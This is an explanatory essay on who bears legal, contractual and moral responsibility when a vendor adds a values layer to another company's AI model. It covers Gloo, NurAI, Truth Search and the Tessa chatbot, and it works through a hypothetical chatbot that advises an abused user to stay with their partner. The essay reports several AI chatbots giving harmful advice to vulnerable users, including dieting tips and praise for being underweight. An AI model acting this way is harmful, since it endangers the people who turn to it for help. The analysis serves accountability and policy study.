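# Who answers when an AI system's values come from a third party

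## What a value layer is and who is involved

A value layer is whatever one firm adds to another company's AI model to give its answers a chosen ethical, religious or political character. It can be a page of instructions, a filter on the answers, a restricted library of sources, a rule for sending different questions to different models, or further training. These models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write by predicting one word after another based on patterns in an enormous amount of text. Few churches, charities or small software firms can afford to train one, so most use another company's model, and a small industry has developed to supply the values separately.

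Three kinds of firm are involved. The *model provider* trains the underlying model and offers access to it. The *value-layer vendor*, or vendor for short, makes and sells the value layer. The *deployer*, which might be a bank, a school or a charity with a website, offers the finished product to users, who may never have heard of the provider or the vendor. One company can fill two of these roles, as several of the companies below do. But when three separate firms are involved and a user comes to harm, each can plausibly argue that the fault lies elsewhere. The provider can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool, the vendor that its layer worked in testing, and the deployer that it bought the service in good faith and has no engineers.

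### How a question travels

Programs reach a model through an API (application programming interface), an internet address that accepts requests in a fixed format. The common format is simple. According to OpenAI's *Chat Completions* reference page, the developer sends a list of messages that make up a conversation, and the model returns a response. Each message carries a label for its role, and one role, "system", is for background instructions that set the context. With a vendor in the middle, a question takes this path:

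1. The user types a question into the deployer's website or app.
2. The deployer's application adds the question to the conversation so far, perhaps with an instruction of its own, and sends the list off.
3. The list arrives at the vendor's server, because the deployer's programmers have entered the vendor's address where the model provider's would otherwise go.
4. The vendor's software rewrites the request. It can put the vendor's principles at the top as a system message, attach passages from approved documents and pick the model that will answer.
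5. The provider's model generates an answer from everything in the list. The provider may run safety checks of its own at this point.
6. The answer goes back to the vendor, whose filter may block or alter it, then to the deployer's application, and then to the screen.

Step 3 takes very little work. UCSB AI Commons' *OpenAI API Reference* describes a similar intermediary at the University of California, Santa Barbara, though it doesn't add any values. Developers keep their existing software and change one setting, the "base URL", which sends their requests through the university's service to models on Amazon's cloud.

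The provider in this chain may not know that the deployer exists. The deployer knows what it sent and what came back. The vendor sees both sides of the exchange but has no view into the model's training. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same split across AI supply chains generally. Developers know their models' limitations and known ways of failing, and do not know how customers will use them. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically able, yet they do the customising for the settings where harm occurs. No one, they conclude, has a complete picture. (Their labels differ: they call the adapting firm the "deployer" and the organisation that puts the product to work the "user".)

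### Five ways to build one

Written principles are the cheapest method. The vendor drafts them in ordinary language, as a single line or a long constitution, and its software attaches them to every request. An edit takes effect with the next request. But the principles are only more text for the model to process, alongside the user's words and on top of habits from training, so they can make a given answer more or less likely but can't guarantee it.

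Routing means the vendor's software chooses among several models for each request. Gloo, an American Christian technology firm, offers this as "intelligent routing", according to its reference page *Completions V2*. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers from models trained by different companies.

An output filter is a second program, often a smaller model, that examines the main model's finished answer and lets it through, rewrites it or replaces it with a stock reply.

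With retrieval, the vendor assembles a collection of documents. Its software searches the collection for passages close in meaning to the question and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. Magisterium AI, a Catholic question-answering app, advertises a database of more than 28,000 Church documents and answers with citations. The collection controls what the system looks up, but what the model learned in training can still affect how it interprets a passage or fills a gap between two passages.

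Fine-tuning is the deepest way to add values to a model. The vendor trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes the numbers inside it, so the values become part of the model instead of being sent with each request. Afterwards, people can find out what those values are only by questioning the model and looking at its answers.

These differences decide who could have noticed a problem and who could have fixed it. Contracts can change the arrangement, but the usual position is roughly this:

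| Part of the layer | Vendor | Model provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Writes and edits them | Receives the text with each request; seldom has reason to read it | Sees them only if the vendor discloses them |
| Routing | Sets the rules | Sees only the requests that reach its own model | May learn which model answered; can sometimes fix the choice |
| Output filter | Writes it and holds the record of what it blocked | Sees nothing after the answer leaves | Sees what comes through |
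| Retrieval | Chooses the documents | Receives the selected passages with the question | Sees citations, if the product shows them |
| Fine-tuning | Chooses the training examples | Hosts the altered model if the training ran on its service; otherwise sees nothing | Sees only the answers |

The provider can also replace or update the model itself, which none of the rows covers. A layer that behaved well on the old version may behave differently on the new one, even though the vendor has not changed the layer's text.

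### Who sells values, and who only asks about them

Longbeard, the company behind Magisterium AI, is among the best-known vendors. It claimed up to 100,000 monthly users in The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025). Another product, Ephrem AI, is due in 2027 to answer moral and spiritual questions, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026). "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, told Shiner (2026) in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, an interview for the Catholic news site Crux, which Longbeard sponsors. That gives Catholics a reason to want their own systems, but an injured user's lawyer could also use it to argue that a vendor controls what its system says. Longbeard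 considers ownership important enough that it has trained some models from scratch, according to the show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*, a podcast interview with Sanders. When a product runs on one of those models, the vendor is also the model provider.

Zetrix AI launched NurAI, a chatbot that follows Islamic law, in Malaysia on 12 August 2025. Bernama's *Malaysia Launches NurAI, World's First Shariah-Compliant LLM Application* (2025) reported that the deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, presented it as a remedy for Western platforms' errors about Islamic rulings. A supervisory board of scholars guides the product. Zetrix's *Malaysia Builds the World’s First Shariah-Aligned AI* invites financial technology firms, Sharia courts, schools and government agencies to build it into their own services, which would make them deployers.

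NurAI's model provider is harder to identify. Salaam Gateway's *Malaysia’s Zetrix AI launches first Shariah-aligned large language model* describes the product as built on the open-source model of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. Free Malaysia Today's *Zetrix unveils AI chatbot for Muslims with DeepSeek’s knowhow* (2025) reports that Zetrix built its own architecture with DeepSeek's methods and the help of about ten DeepSeek researchers. A court would treat DeepSeek very differently depending on whether it supplied part of the product, as in the first account, or advice, as in the second. A Sharia court or a bank considering adopting NurAI could not tell from the public reports which account is right.

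Saudi Arabia's state-owned HUMAIN trained its own model, set the model's values and runs the app built on it, so there is nobody else in the chain to blame. It launched the app, a chat service based on its Arabic model ALLaM, in August 2025 (HUMAIN, 2025). Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* reports that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model, partly to align it with Islamic values.

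The clearest public dispute over who chose what involves Truth Search AI, a search tool that runs on the API of Perplexity, an AI search company. Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, began a public test of the tool on 6 August 2025. For Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), reporters put seven questions to the tool and to Perplexity's free website, including what happened on January 6, 2021 and whether Trump lost the 2020 election. Most of the answers were similar, but the sources did not overlap. On Truth Social, Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven answers, and the other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Perplexity's site used Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR, Politico and others.

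The test covered only seven questions on one day, and Trump Media had been suing Axios for defamation since 2023, but a complete lack of overlap on matched questions is hard to attribute to chance. Perplexity's spokesperson told Axios that Truth Social was one of tens of thousands of API customers that build to their own specifications, and that Truth Social alone would set any limit on sources. TechCrunch's *Truth Social’s AI search is powered by Perplexity* (2025) likewise reported that the platform controls the choice of sources. Perplexity did not confirm that Truth Social had set a limit, Trump Media's announcement mentioned none, and Trump Media did not reply to Axios. Perplexity was more forthcoming about the partnership itself. eWeek's *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity* quoted its chief business officer as "excited to partner" with Truth Social.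 The deployer apparently built its own value layer out of a setting that the supplier offers to every customer, and even with only two firms in the chain, neither publicly took responsibility for the choice.

The large laboratories also take an interest in religion. Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had met scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic said that the work "isn't about aligning our models with any one tradition's worldview". The clergy in these meetings advise, but the laboratory decides what to do with the advice and trains the model, so responsibility for the result does not pass to another firm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of ChatGPT reflecting something like a weighted average of humanity's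 moral view. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that such blending mixes traditions together until it "makes sense of none" of them. If he is right, believers who want answers from within their own tradition will keep looking elsewhere, and vendors will still have customers.

An informal comparison in The Washington Stand's *Can AI's Crazy Train Be Derailed?* (2025) shows how much a value layer can change a chatbot's advice. Its editor, Jared Bridges, told eight chatbots that a friend believed demons were oppressing him, and asked how to help. None of the six mainstream products suggested prayer. Dominion, a Christian product that starts from Southern Baptist theology, listed prayer first, followed by seven more steps, each with a Bible verse. Bridges mentions a suicide-prevention number in the other Christian product's reply but none in Dominion's.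 He asked one question once and calls his observations non-scientific. Still, a friend with this belief may be ill, and the choice of chatbot could affect whether he sees a doctor.

### The family-advice example

An invented case can carry the question through the different bodies of law. A charity runs a chat service for people with troubles at home. It licenses a value layer from a vendor, and the layer gives great weight to keeping families together. The vendor runs the layer on a large provider's general-purpose model. One night a user writes that their partner gets rough after drinking and that last week it left bruises. The service advises patience. The user stays, and the partner injures them badly. Medical bills, lost earnings and the rest come to 200,000 in the local currency. (The partner is liable too, of course, but has no money.)

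The words on the screen are the same in all three versions of what happened behind them.

In one example of failure by design, the vendor's written principles call for patience and reconciliation, treat separation as a last resort and make no exception for violence. Every part of the system, including the value layer, works as specified, and the specified value causes the harm.

**Failure to apply.** Here the vendor did consider violence, and it sold the layer with a filter that replaces any advice to stay with a shelter's number once a user has described being hurt. That night the filter's server times out. The vendor's software lets answers through unchecked when this happens, so the user gets the advice to stay that the charity had paid to prevent.

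In a **failure by interaction**, the model and the layer each behave acceptably alone but fail together. Here, the layer's principles make an exception for danger but rely on the model to detect it. The provider has trained the model not to label anyone an abuser from a few details and, in unclear cases, to give a measured reply that ends with a helpline number. The model rated the message as unclear, so the exception did not apply, and it left out the number because the vendor's instructions called for short replies focused on reconciliation. Without the layer, the model would have given the number. With a model quicker to detect danger, the exception would have applied.

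The third version is difficult for any rule that depends on finding someone at fault. Reed and colleagues list it as one of three reasons why an organisation at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk. The risk can arise from the way the suppliers' technologies combine, rather than from any single supplier's decision, and may stay hidden until the product is in use. The other two reasons are that suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk.

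### Four meanings of "answering"

The question of who answers for the 200,000 is really at least four questions, and people who argue about AI responsibility often switch between them.

A firm can answer to a regulator, a public authority that enforces rules of conduct and can act before anyone is hurt. Reed and colleagues recount that Italy's data protection authority temporarily prohibited ChatGPT in March 2023 because the service was including personal data in its answers without a legitimate ground. Such an order stops or changes a practice, but it does not compensate anyone the practice has hurt. Complying with the regulator's rules also does not prove that a firm owes no damages. The charity might keep every log and train every member of staff as the rules require, and the user would still have been injured.

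A firm can answer to the injured person by paying compensation. In such a case, a court asks whether somebody was at fault or supplied a defective product, whether that caused the injury, and how large the loss was. The legal tests for a company that made only one part of the product vary from place to place, and they matter a great deal to vendors and model providers.

The firms can also answer to each other. Their contracts may contain an indemnity, which is a promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other side, and a liability cap, which limits what one side can recover from the other. Suppose the charity pays the user the full 200,000 and turns to the vendor, whose contract caps recovery at a year's fees of 12,000. The charity bears the remaining 188,000 because it agreed to the cap. The user signed nothing with the vendor, so if the law gives the user a direct claim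 against the vendor, the cap will not normally reduce it. The terms of such a contract mostly reflect which firm had more bargaining power, so they are little guide to who did wrong.

People bear moral blame for their choices whether or not any law covers them. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's commission on AI, told Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI*, that technologies "are products marked by those who develop them". On that view, the people who wrote a family-first rule with no exception for violence bear blame even if a court never hears of them, and so, perhaps, does the charity manager who chose that layer for a service that frightened people were bound to use. Firms can split the payment for the user's loss of 200,000, but blame need not be split, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same decision.

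Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, argue that putting the whole regulatory burden on one party doesn't match where moral responsibility lies. They would still hold the organisation at the end of the chain primarily responsible, but with more recognition of what its suppliers contributed. Their answer covers regulation and doesn't settle who makes the other payments. In the failure by design, a court might hold the vendor fully liable, and most people would say that the vendor deserved it. If the vendor is a start-up with no insurance and no money, the user will have to seek compensation from the charity or the model provider, or go without.

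## Gloo AI Studio and the contracts around it

Gloo, the Christian technology firm whose routing system appeared earlier, publishes its marketing, technical documentation and standard contract. Because its shares trade on Nasdaq, it must also disclose its risks to investors. An outsider can therefore trace one value layer from its marketing to its contract terms, and work out who would pay if a product on similar terms failed the charity's user.

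### The product

Gloo launched AI Studio in March 2026 as a platform on which churches, charities and software firms build their own AI applications. It offers models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with open-source ones, which anyone can download and run. Skytland, who runs Gloo's developer programme, counts 19 models and writes in *The Platform Built for Developers Who Care What Their AI Does* that customers can use them plain or "harnessed" by Gloo's values-aligned layer.

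The harness is a set of checks around the model. In *Introducing Gloo AI Studio*, Abernathy writes that input guardrails screen the user's question, a model answers it, and output guardrails examine the answer. Gloo also attaches policy controls that tell each model how to behave. A developer whose program already works with OpenAI's interface needs to change only the login step and the web address to use Gloo.

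By Gloo's own descriptions, instructions and filters make up a good part of the harness, though Skytland presents it as deeper than a system prompt or a bolted-on filter and compares those to duct tape. The main difference is that Gloo maintains the instructions and filters and runs them on its own servers. Customers don't have to build the safeguard themselves, but they have little control over it.

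Customers do control one important setting. Gloo's technical guide, *Completions*, lists three options for a field named "tradition", which are evangelical, catholic and mainline (the older and generally more liberal Protestant churches). If the customer leaves the field out, the answer takes a general Christian perspective. The customer picks the tradition, but Gloo decides how that choice changes the answer. If a charity chose a tradition and the advice then leaned too heavily on saving the marriage, the charity and Gloo could each say that the other had chosen that value.

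Gloo returns data with each answer that would help settle such an argument. The data shows which model produced the answer, which tradition applied and, where Gloo's software chose the model, the software's confidence in that choice. The provider field always reads "Gloo AI", even when the model is OpenAI's, but the model's name shows who made it. A deployer that saves this data can at least establish whose model produced the answer the injured user received.

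As of November 2026, Gloo charges 6.5% extra for safety screening, according to its *Endpoint Types*. Customers who send requests to an address containing the word "direct" pay the model's published rate. Gloo screens nothing on these addresses and warns that safety there is the application's responsibility. Customers who pay the extra use an address containing the word "guarded", where Gloo refuses unsafe requests and replaces unsafe replies before the user sees them. It doesn't check the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and it leaves the customer to decide whether to display that reasoning.

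Whether the value layer runs at all depends on one word in a web address. An older address ending in "v1/responses" looks like a predecessor of the guarded service, but Gloo warns that it has no guardrails or moderation. A charity's programmer could cause a failure to apply the value layer by copying the wrong address, and the charity would go on believing that it had bought a filter. Gloo would have a good defence because it had published a warning.

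Skytland names several customers. The Nitrogen Urban Network has launched seven apps, most recently a discipleship platform that connects church leaders with their congregations. Dale Wallace is building LYTE, an AI life coach intended to protect children and families from the content risks of mainstream AI tools. Lars Ostervold's Launch teaches coding. Gloo itself uses the platform for Ministry Chat, an assistant that answers congregants from their church's material. Gloo supplies nearly everything for Ministry Chat except the material and the congregation, which come from the church that buys it.

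In its launch announcement, Gloo suggested further uses, including digital chaplaincy tools and pastoral care. A chat service for people with trouble at home would fit that list. Gloo described the models' responses there as "aligned and designed to be safe", which describes effort more than results. Gloo makes stronger claims on its other pages. On *Best Models, Made Better*, it calls the product "both powerful and principled" and claims to evaluate safety in six dimensions: physical, ethical, emotional, factual, theological and security. (Gloo also grades other companies' models on its own benchmark, described in Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026).) Skytland makes the strongest claim, that every request, response and deployment runs through the same framework, which can't be true of a request to a direct address.

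### What the customer agrees to

Two documents make up the standard contract. Gloo last revised its main terms of service in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and still had that version online in May 2026. Gloo's *AI Studio Supplemental Terms of Service* took effect in January 2025 and override the main terms wherever the two conflict. Both documents predate the 2026 launch. Gloo does not commit itself in either one to a particular set of values or to a filter that works. The closest it comes is an opening line in the supplement about "ethical and redemptive uses of AI".

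Under the supplement, customers take the output "as is" and use it at their sole risk. They agree not to rely on it for facts or in place of professional advice, and they accept that the service is "not intended to provide any kind of advice or information". That last term seems to conflict with the purpose of an AI life coach, which is to give advice.

The customer's best basis for a claim is in the main terms, where Gloo promises commercially reasonable care and skill. But Gloo disclaims all warranties in the supplement, which prevails if the two conflict. A customer's lawyer would reply that they don't conflict, because care in running a service is different from the quality of its answers, and an arbitrator could accept or reject that argument.

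Gloo gives no warranty on third-party offerings and accepts no liability for claims related to them. It doesn't define "third-party offerings", and the model inside AI Studio usually comes from a third party. Read broadly, the exclusion would let Gloo decline any claim in which the model contributed to the harm, including every failure by interaction. One argument against that reading is that Gloo agrees elsewhere in the main terms to remain responsible for its own obligations when it uses subcontractors.

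The customer also can't easily hold Gloo to its marketing. The two documents are the entire agreement about AI Studio, so a line from a blog post doesn't normally become a term of the contract. A customer might have a claim for misrepresentation if it could prove that a specific false statement persuaded it to buy. "Powerful and principled" is too vague for that, but a statement that every request passes through the safety layer might be specific enough.

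The indemnities favour Gloo. Gloo will defend a paying customer only against claims that Gloo's product infringes a patent or copyright. The customer has to defend Gloo against any claim relating to the customer's use of the product, and pay whatever a court awards. Gloo controls the defence in both cases. It caps its liability at the customer's direct damages, up to the amount paid for the product in the three months before the claim, or $100 for free products. The customer's promise to defend Gloo has no cap.

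Other clauses matter more than they seem to at first:

- Customers alone must work out which laws, professional standards and duties to report abuse apply to them. A charity that hears about violence at home may well have such duties.
- Customers may not monitor the "availability, performance or functionality" of AI Studio. Gloo sells monitoring tools of its own, but on a plain reading the charity would break the contract by running its own hourly check that the filter was up.
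- Customers may not make AI Studio available to third parties, although the whole purpose of the product is to power apps for the public. The supplement does refer to customers' own apps and websites, so Gloo presumably means only resale. A charity would be wise to get that in writing, because it also has to defend Gloo against claims relating to the charity's own breach.

Suppliers of accounting and email software have used similar wording for decades. It works tolerably well when a failure loses the customer a few hours of work at most, but a vendor of moral guidance uses it for a product whose failure could lead to an injury.

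### What Gloo tells investors

Companies write contracts to limit what they owe, but they disclose every danger in a prospectus because investors can sue over the ones left out. Gloo is therefore franker about its risks in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in June 2026 for a sale of shares, than on its sales pages. It warns that its generative AI may produce output that is "misleading, insecure, inaccurate, harmful or otherwise flawed", and that this could expose it to legal liability. It also says that many of its AI features may rely on outside service providers, whose failures could cause errors in its own operations. It lists AI technologies and product liability among the subjects of possible future lawsuits.

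Almost every software company includes warnings like these in its filings, so they are poor evidence that Gloo expects a particular claim. They do show that Gloo doesn't think its customer terms have removed the risk. The customer's acceptance of sole risk binds only the customer, not the person using the chat, who never agreed to it.

Gloo says it buys insurance for errors and omissions, cybersecurity, general business liabilities and several other risks. It also says it cannot, or may not be able to, insure some risks, including future ones tied to new products. If claims exceed its policy limits, it pays the excess itself.

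Gloo might not have the money to cover that excess. It lost $158.7 million in the year to January 2026 and held $33 million in cash at the end of April. Its management concluded that there was substantial doubt about whether it could keep operating and paying its bills (continue as a "going concern") over the following twelve months. In July it sold seven million shares for $22.75 million, according to *Church-focused tech company holds stock sale amid losses* (Lykins, 2026). Gloo used $17.1 million of cash in the quarter to April, so at that pace the proceeds would last about four months. Even a customer who negotiated a generous indemnity would have to consider whether Gloo or its insurer could honour it.

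### The model providers' terms

Gloo is itself a customer of the laboratories whose models it offers. It may have negotiated its own deals with them, but those negotiations would have started from the laboratories' standard terms.

In their standard business terms of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to defend paying customers against claims that the service or its output infringed someone's intellectual property. Neither promised to defend them against claims from people harmed by an answer. Both limited liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. That period is longer than Gloo's, and a firm like Gloo pays a laboratory for all its customers' traffic, so the limit could be large. But to recover any money, the firm would first have to show that the laboratory had broken a promise, and the laboratories promise very little about what a model will say.

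OpenAI's customers agreed to cover claims arising from the applications they build, so if the charity's user sued OpenAI, the vendor would probably have to cover the claim. Anthropic asked its customers to cover only claims about their inputs or about use that broke its policies. A system message that puts family unity first is an input, so in the failure by design the vendor might owe Anthropic a defence as well.

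Many firms reach the same models through a cloud company such as Amazon, whose Bedrock service resells models from Anthropic and others. Amazon's intellectual-property indemnity mainly covers its own AI products, and a customer who picks another laboratory's model also accepts that laboratory's terms. The reseller is one more company in the chain of contracts, but it has not agreed to pay for an injury.

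Some of Gloo's products have not been backed by a contract with an AI laboratory. Gloo's 2025 page *Our AI Models* emphasized models that Gloo had fine-tuned for faith communities. In June 2026, Gloo told investors that it builds its fine-tuned models on open-source ones and that open-source licensors generally offer no warranties or indemnities. If a model built this way gives the dangerous answer, the vendor has nobody further up the supply chain to hold responsible.

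The laboratories also restrict what customers may build, and customers have to hold their own users to the same rules. Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 classified therapy and mental health guidance as high-risk uses. If such advice goes to consumers, a qualified professional has to review it first, and the customer has to disclose that AI is involved. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

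Nobody at the charity reviews answers at two in the morning. If its service counts as therapy, the firms in the chain were already breaking the review rule in Anthropic's policy before the user wrote in, and the vendor has much weaker grounds to complain about the model. If it counts as friendly guidance, the rule doesn't apply. Advice to someone whose partner drinks and hits them falls between the two, and each firm would have a reason to classify it differently.

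In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes the character and priorities it trains its Claude models to have. Anthropic calls businesses that build on Claude "operators". By accepting its usage policies, they take responsibility for ensuring that people use Claude appropriately on their platforms. Operators can restrict Claude's topics, give it a persona and adjust many of its habits, but they can't turn it against its users. Whatever an operator instructs, Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and to point them to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk.

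The emergency rule is directly relevant to the failure by interaction, in which the model left out a helpline number because the vendor had demanded short replies. Under that rule, a Claude model that recognised a danger to life should have given safety information anyway. But the model in the example had rated the message as unclear, so the rule might not have been triggered. A lawyer for the user could still cite the constitution to show what a leading laboratory considers a reasonable minimum, and ask why the vendor wrote instructions that conflicted with it. However, the constitution describes how Anthropic hopes the model will behave. It isn't a warranty, and Anthropic owes no customer a refund when the model behaves differently.

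### Who pays the 200,000

Suppose the charity's vendor uses Gloo's terms word for word, and the charity pays it 2,000 a month, twice the fee assumed earlier. A user sues the charity and wins 200,000, and the charity then claims against the vendor. The terms cap the vendor's liability at three months' fees, or 6,000, so the charity bears the other 194,000 even if it wins its claim on every point.

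The charity might not get the 6,000 either. The vendor owes only direct damages, and would argue that money paid to an injured outsider is an indirect loss. The cap also depends on what the charity paid in the three months before the claim, not before the injury. If the charity cancels the service and claims half a year later, that amount could be zero. The charity has two years to bring its claim, whereas an injured person in New York generally has three years to sue for negligence. If a user sues in the third year, the charity could be liable after its own deadline has passed. It would also have to take its claim to an arbitrator, possibly in Denver, with the loser paying the winner's costs, and few charities would risk that for 6,000.

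The user might sue the vendor instead. The charity would still pay, because it has promised to defend the vendor and cover whatever the court awards. If the defence costs 50,000, the charity's bill rises to 250,000. The vendor also decides how to run the case. The table does not include the charity's own legal fees.

| What happens | Charity bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|
| User wins against the charity, which recovers the full cap | 194,000 | 6,000 |
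| User wins against the charity, which cancelled months before claiming | 200,000 | 0 |
| User wins against the vendor, and the charity honours its indemnity | 250,000 | 0 |
| User wins against the vendor, and a court refuses to enforce the indemnity | 0, or a share if the charity was also at fault | 250,000, or the remainder |
| User wins against the vendor, and the charity is insolvent | Whatever it has left | The rest |

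The vendor also has a case, partly because it charges little for its layer. If it charges as Gloo does, about 1,878 of the charity's 2,000 a month pays for the model and about 122 pays for the guardrails, moderation and values. The vendor would have to collect that 122 every month for more than 130 years to cover this one payment. A small vendor can't accept liability for every conversation at that price. It could buy insurance, charge much more or turn away customers such as domestic-violence charities, but any of these might leave some users with no service.

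The charity's chance of recovering anything also depends on how the system failed. In the failure by design, it would struggle to show a breach, because the vendor delivered what it had specified and the charity had agreed to use the product only if it suited the intended purpose. In the failure to apply, the charity can at least argue that letting answers through unchecked when a filter times out falls short of reasonable care. In the failure by interaction, the vendor would point to the exclusion for third-party offerings and blame the model. A deployer can weaken that argument in advance by fixing one model and testing the layer on it. Gloo recommends a fixed model for live products.

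### What a court might refuse to enforce

New York law governs Gloo's terms, and New York's courts generally hold businesses to the contracts they sign. The courts make an exception for gross negligence, meaning conduct so careless that it shows reckless disregard for other people's rights. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), the state's highest court considered a company that monitored fire alarms under a contract that limited its liability. A dispatcher who had misunderstood a call from a Manhattan skyscraper ignored the building's alarm signals while a fire spread. The court held that a contract can't limit a company's liability for its own gross negligence, and that a trial would have to decide whether the dispatcher had been grossly negligent.

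A filter that should have caught a dangerous answer is much like a fire alarm. A single timeout looks like ordinary carelessness at most, and the cap would probably hold. That would be much more doubtful if the vendor's engineers had known that the filter failed every few days and that dangerous advice went out when it did, but had left it alone because customers dislike blocked answers. The evidence for that would be in the vendor's logs and emails. An arbitrator might order the vendor to hand them over, but the charity would have to spend money to get that far.

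The charity's indemnity may be easier to enforce than the vendor's liability cap. In *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk* (1985), the same court held that public policy defeats an indemnity only to the extent that it covers injuries the protected party caused intentionally. The court reasoned that an indemnity changes who pays but doesn't stop the victim from recovering. A grossly negligent vendor could therefore lose its cap when the charity claims against it, yet still make the charity pay when a user claims against the vendor. The charity's better argument is that Gloo ties the indemnity to the customer's use of the product without mentioning its own negligence, so a court would have to decide whether the parties meant to cover harm that the vendor itself caused. New York courts have enforced broad wording of this kind when they thought the intention was plain.

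The user signed none of these contracts and isn't bound by them. In its main terms, Gloo denies liability for content to the customer "or any other third party", but a charity can't waive the user's right to sue. The terms also give outsiders no rights, so the user can't sue the vendor for breaking a promise it made to the charity. The user's claim has to rest on negligence, product liability or another part of the general law.

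The charity's own terms of use differ because the user may have clicked to accept them. Courts are wary of clauses that waive an ordinary person's claim for bodily injury. In the United Kingdom, a trader can't exclude liability to a consumer for injury caused by its negligence. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, a firm can't contract out of its liability to an injured person.

The same night's events may therefore go through two separate proceedings. The user sues in open court, while the charity and vendor arbitrate their dispute privately, and Gloo's terms bar the arbitrator from joining other people's claims unless both sides agree. A jury could find that the charity had good reason to trust the filter, and an arbitrator could find that the charity should have tested it, and the charity would lose money under both findings.

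### Better terms and insurance

A customer with bargaining power can change much of this. It could ask for a separate, higher cap for bodily injury, set at the level of the vendor's insurance. It could also limit its own indemnity to harm it causes and get a matching indemnity from the vendor. A few technical promises might help the charity more than either change: that the service blocks answers when the filter is down, that the vendor gives notice before the model changes, and that the charity may test the product whenever it likes and keep the records. Governments go further and write their own contract clauses. Gloo told investors that it had more than 25 customers paying over $1 million a year. Customers of that size can presumably get some of these changes, but a charity paying 2,000 a month will usually get the standard form.

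Gloo's main terms prevail over an order form that contradicts them, and the AI Studio supplement overrides both. A higher cap written into an order form could therefore have no effect. To make a concession binding, the parties would need to sign an amendment that names the clauses it replaces.

Suppose the charity did negotiate a cap of 250,000 for bodily injury, an express promise to cover payments to injured users, and an indemnity that excludes harm the vendor causes. In the failure to apply, the charity could recover the full 200,000 if the vendor had the money. In the failure by design, the new clauses might change nothing, because the charity approved the principles and the vendor followed them. For that case, the charity would need a further promise about the content of the layer, for example that the product will never advise anyone to stay with a person who is hurting them. A vendor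 can test whether its product does this, which makes the promise easier to give than a general assurance of safety.

Insurance would normally fill the remaining gap, but the market has moved toward excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. A narrower version excludes only personal and advertising injury, and another applies to coverage for products and completed work. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drew up an even wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. It applies to almost any use of AI.

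Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, so two charities with the same broker can have very different cover. In the family-advice example, the user suffered a bodily injury that arose out of a chatbot's answer. Under an ordinary general liability policy, the charity could argue for cover for the user's claim and possibly for its promise to defend the vendor. With the broad exclusion, the insurer would refuse both, and the charity would have to pay from its reserves. An errors-and-omissions policy, the usual cover for bad advice or faulty software, may not help, because many exclude bodily injury.

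Some insurers have entered a market that others are leaving. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for AI failures, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. An underwriter will want to know how a system behaves before quoting a price. A charity that has agreed not to monitor its vendor's product, and has kept no records of which model produced each answer, will have little evidence to provide.

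## The Tessa chatbot and the problem of finding which layer failed

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, took down a chatbot called Tessa that had been giving website visitors dieting tips. University researchers had written Tessa's original programme, a company now called Cass ran the software, and NEDA offered it to the public. Within days they disagreed about what had changed in the software and who had known about it.

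Tessa is older than the value layers on sale today, and its makers worked in the opposite order. They wrote the values first, as a script, and Cass added a generative model later. But NEDA, like the charity in the family-advice example, served vulnerable users with a supplier's product and could see little of what went on inside it.

### From a script to generated answers

The researchers, at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere, started from an online prevention programme that worked better when a human moderator encouraged the users. Moderators cost too much for a large audience, so the team wrote a chatbot version, Body Positive, for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. It had an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022)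 describes the chatbot as rule-based, meaning that people wrote the replies in advance and the software chose among them. Cass, then named X2AI, supplied the platform.

Scripted replies can also go wrong. An early version of Tessa's script asked users when they had felt best about their bodies. One wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa replied that it was awesome to recognise such a moment. The team caught exchanges like this by reading the transcripts every month for half a year. The review covered more than 150,000 messages and took at most 60 hours. The team could then rewrite the replies without the company's help. From March 2020 onward, they found only minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments.

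Some of Tessa's software belonged to X2AI. The company's modules handled crises, swearing and users' questions, and its proprietary AI classified comments as positive or negative. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based.

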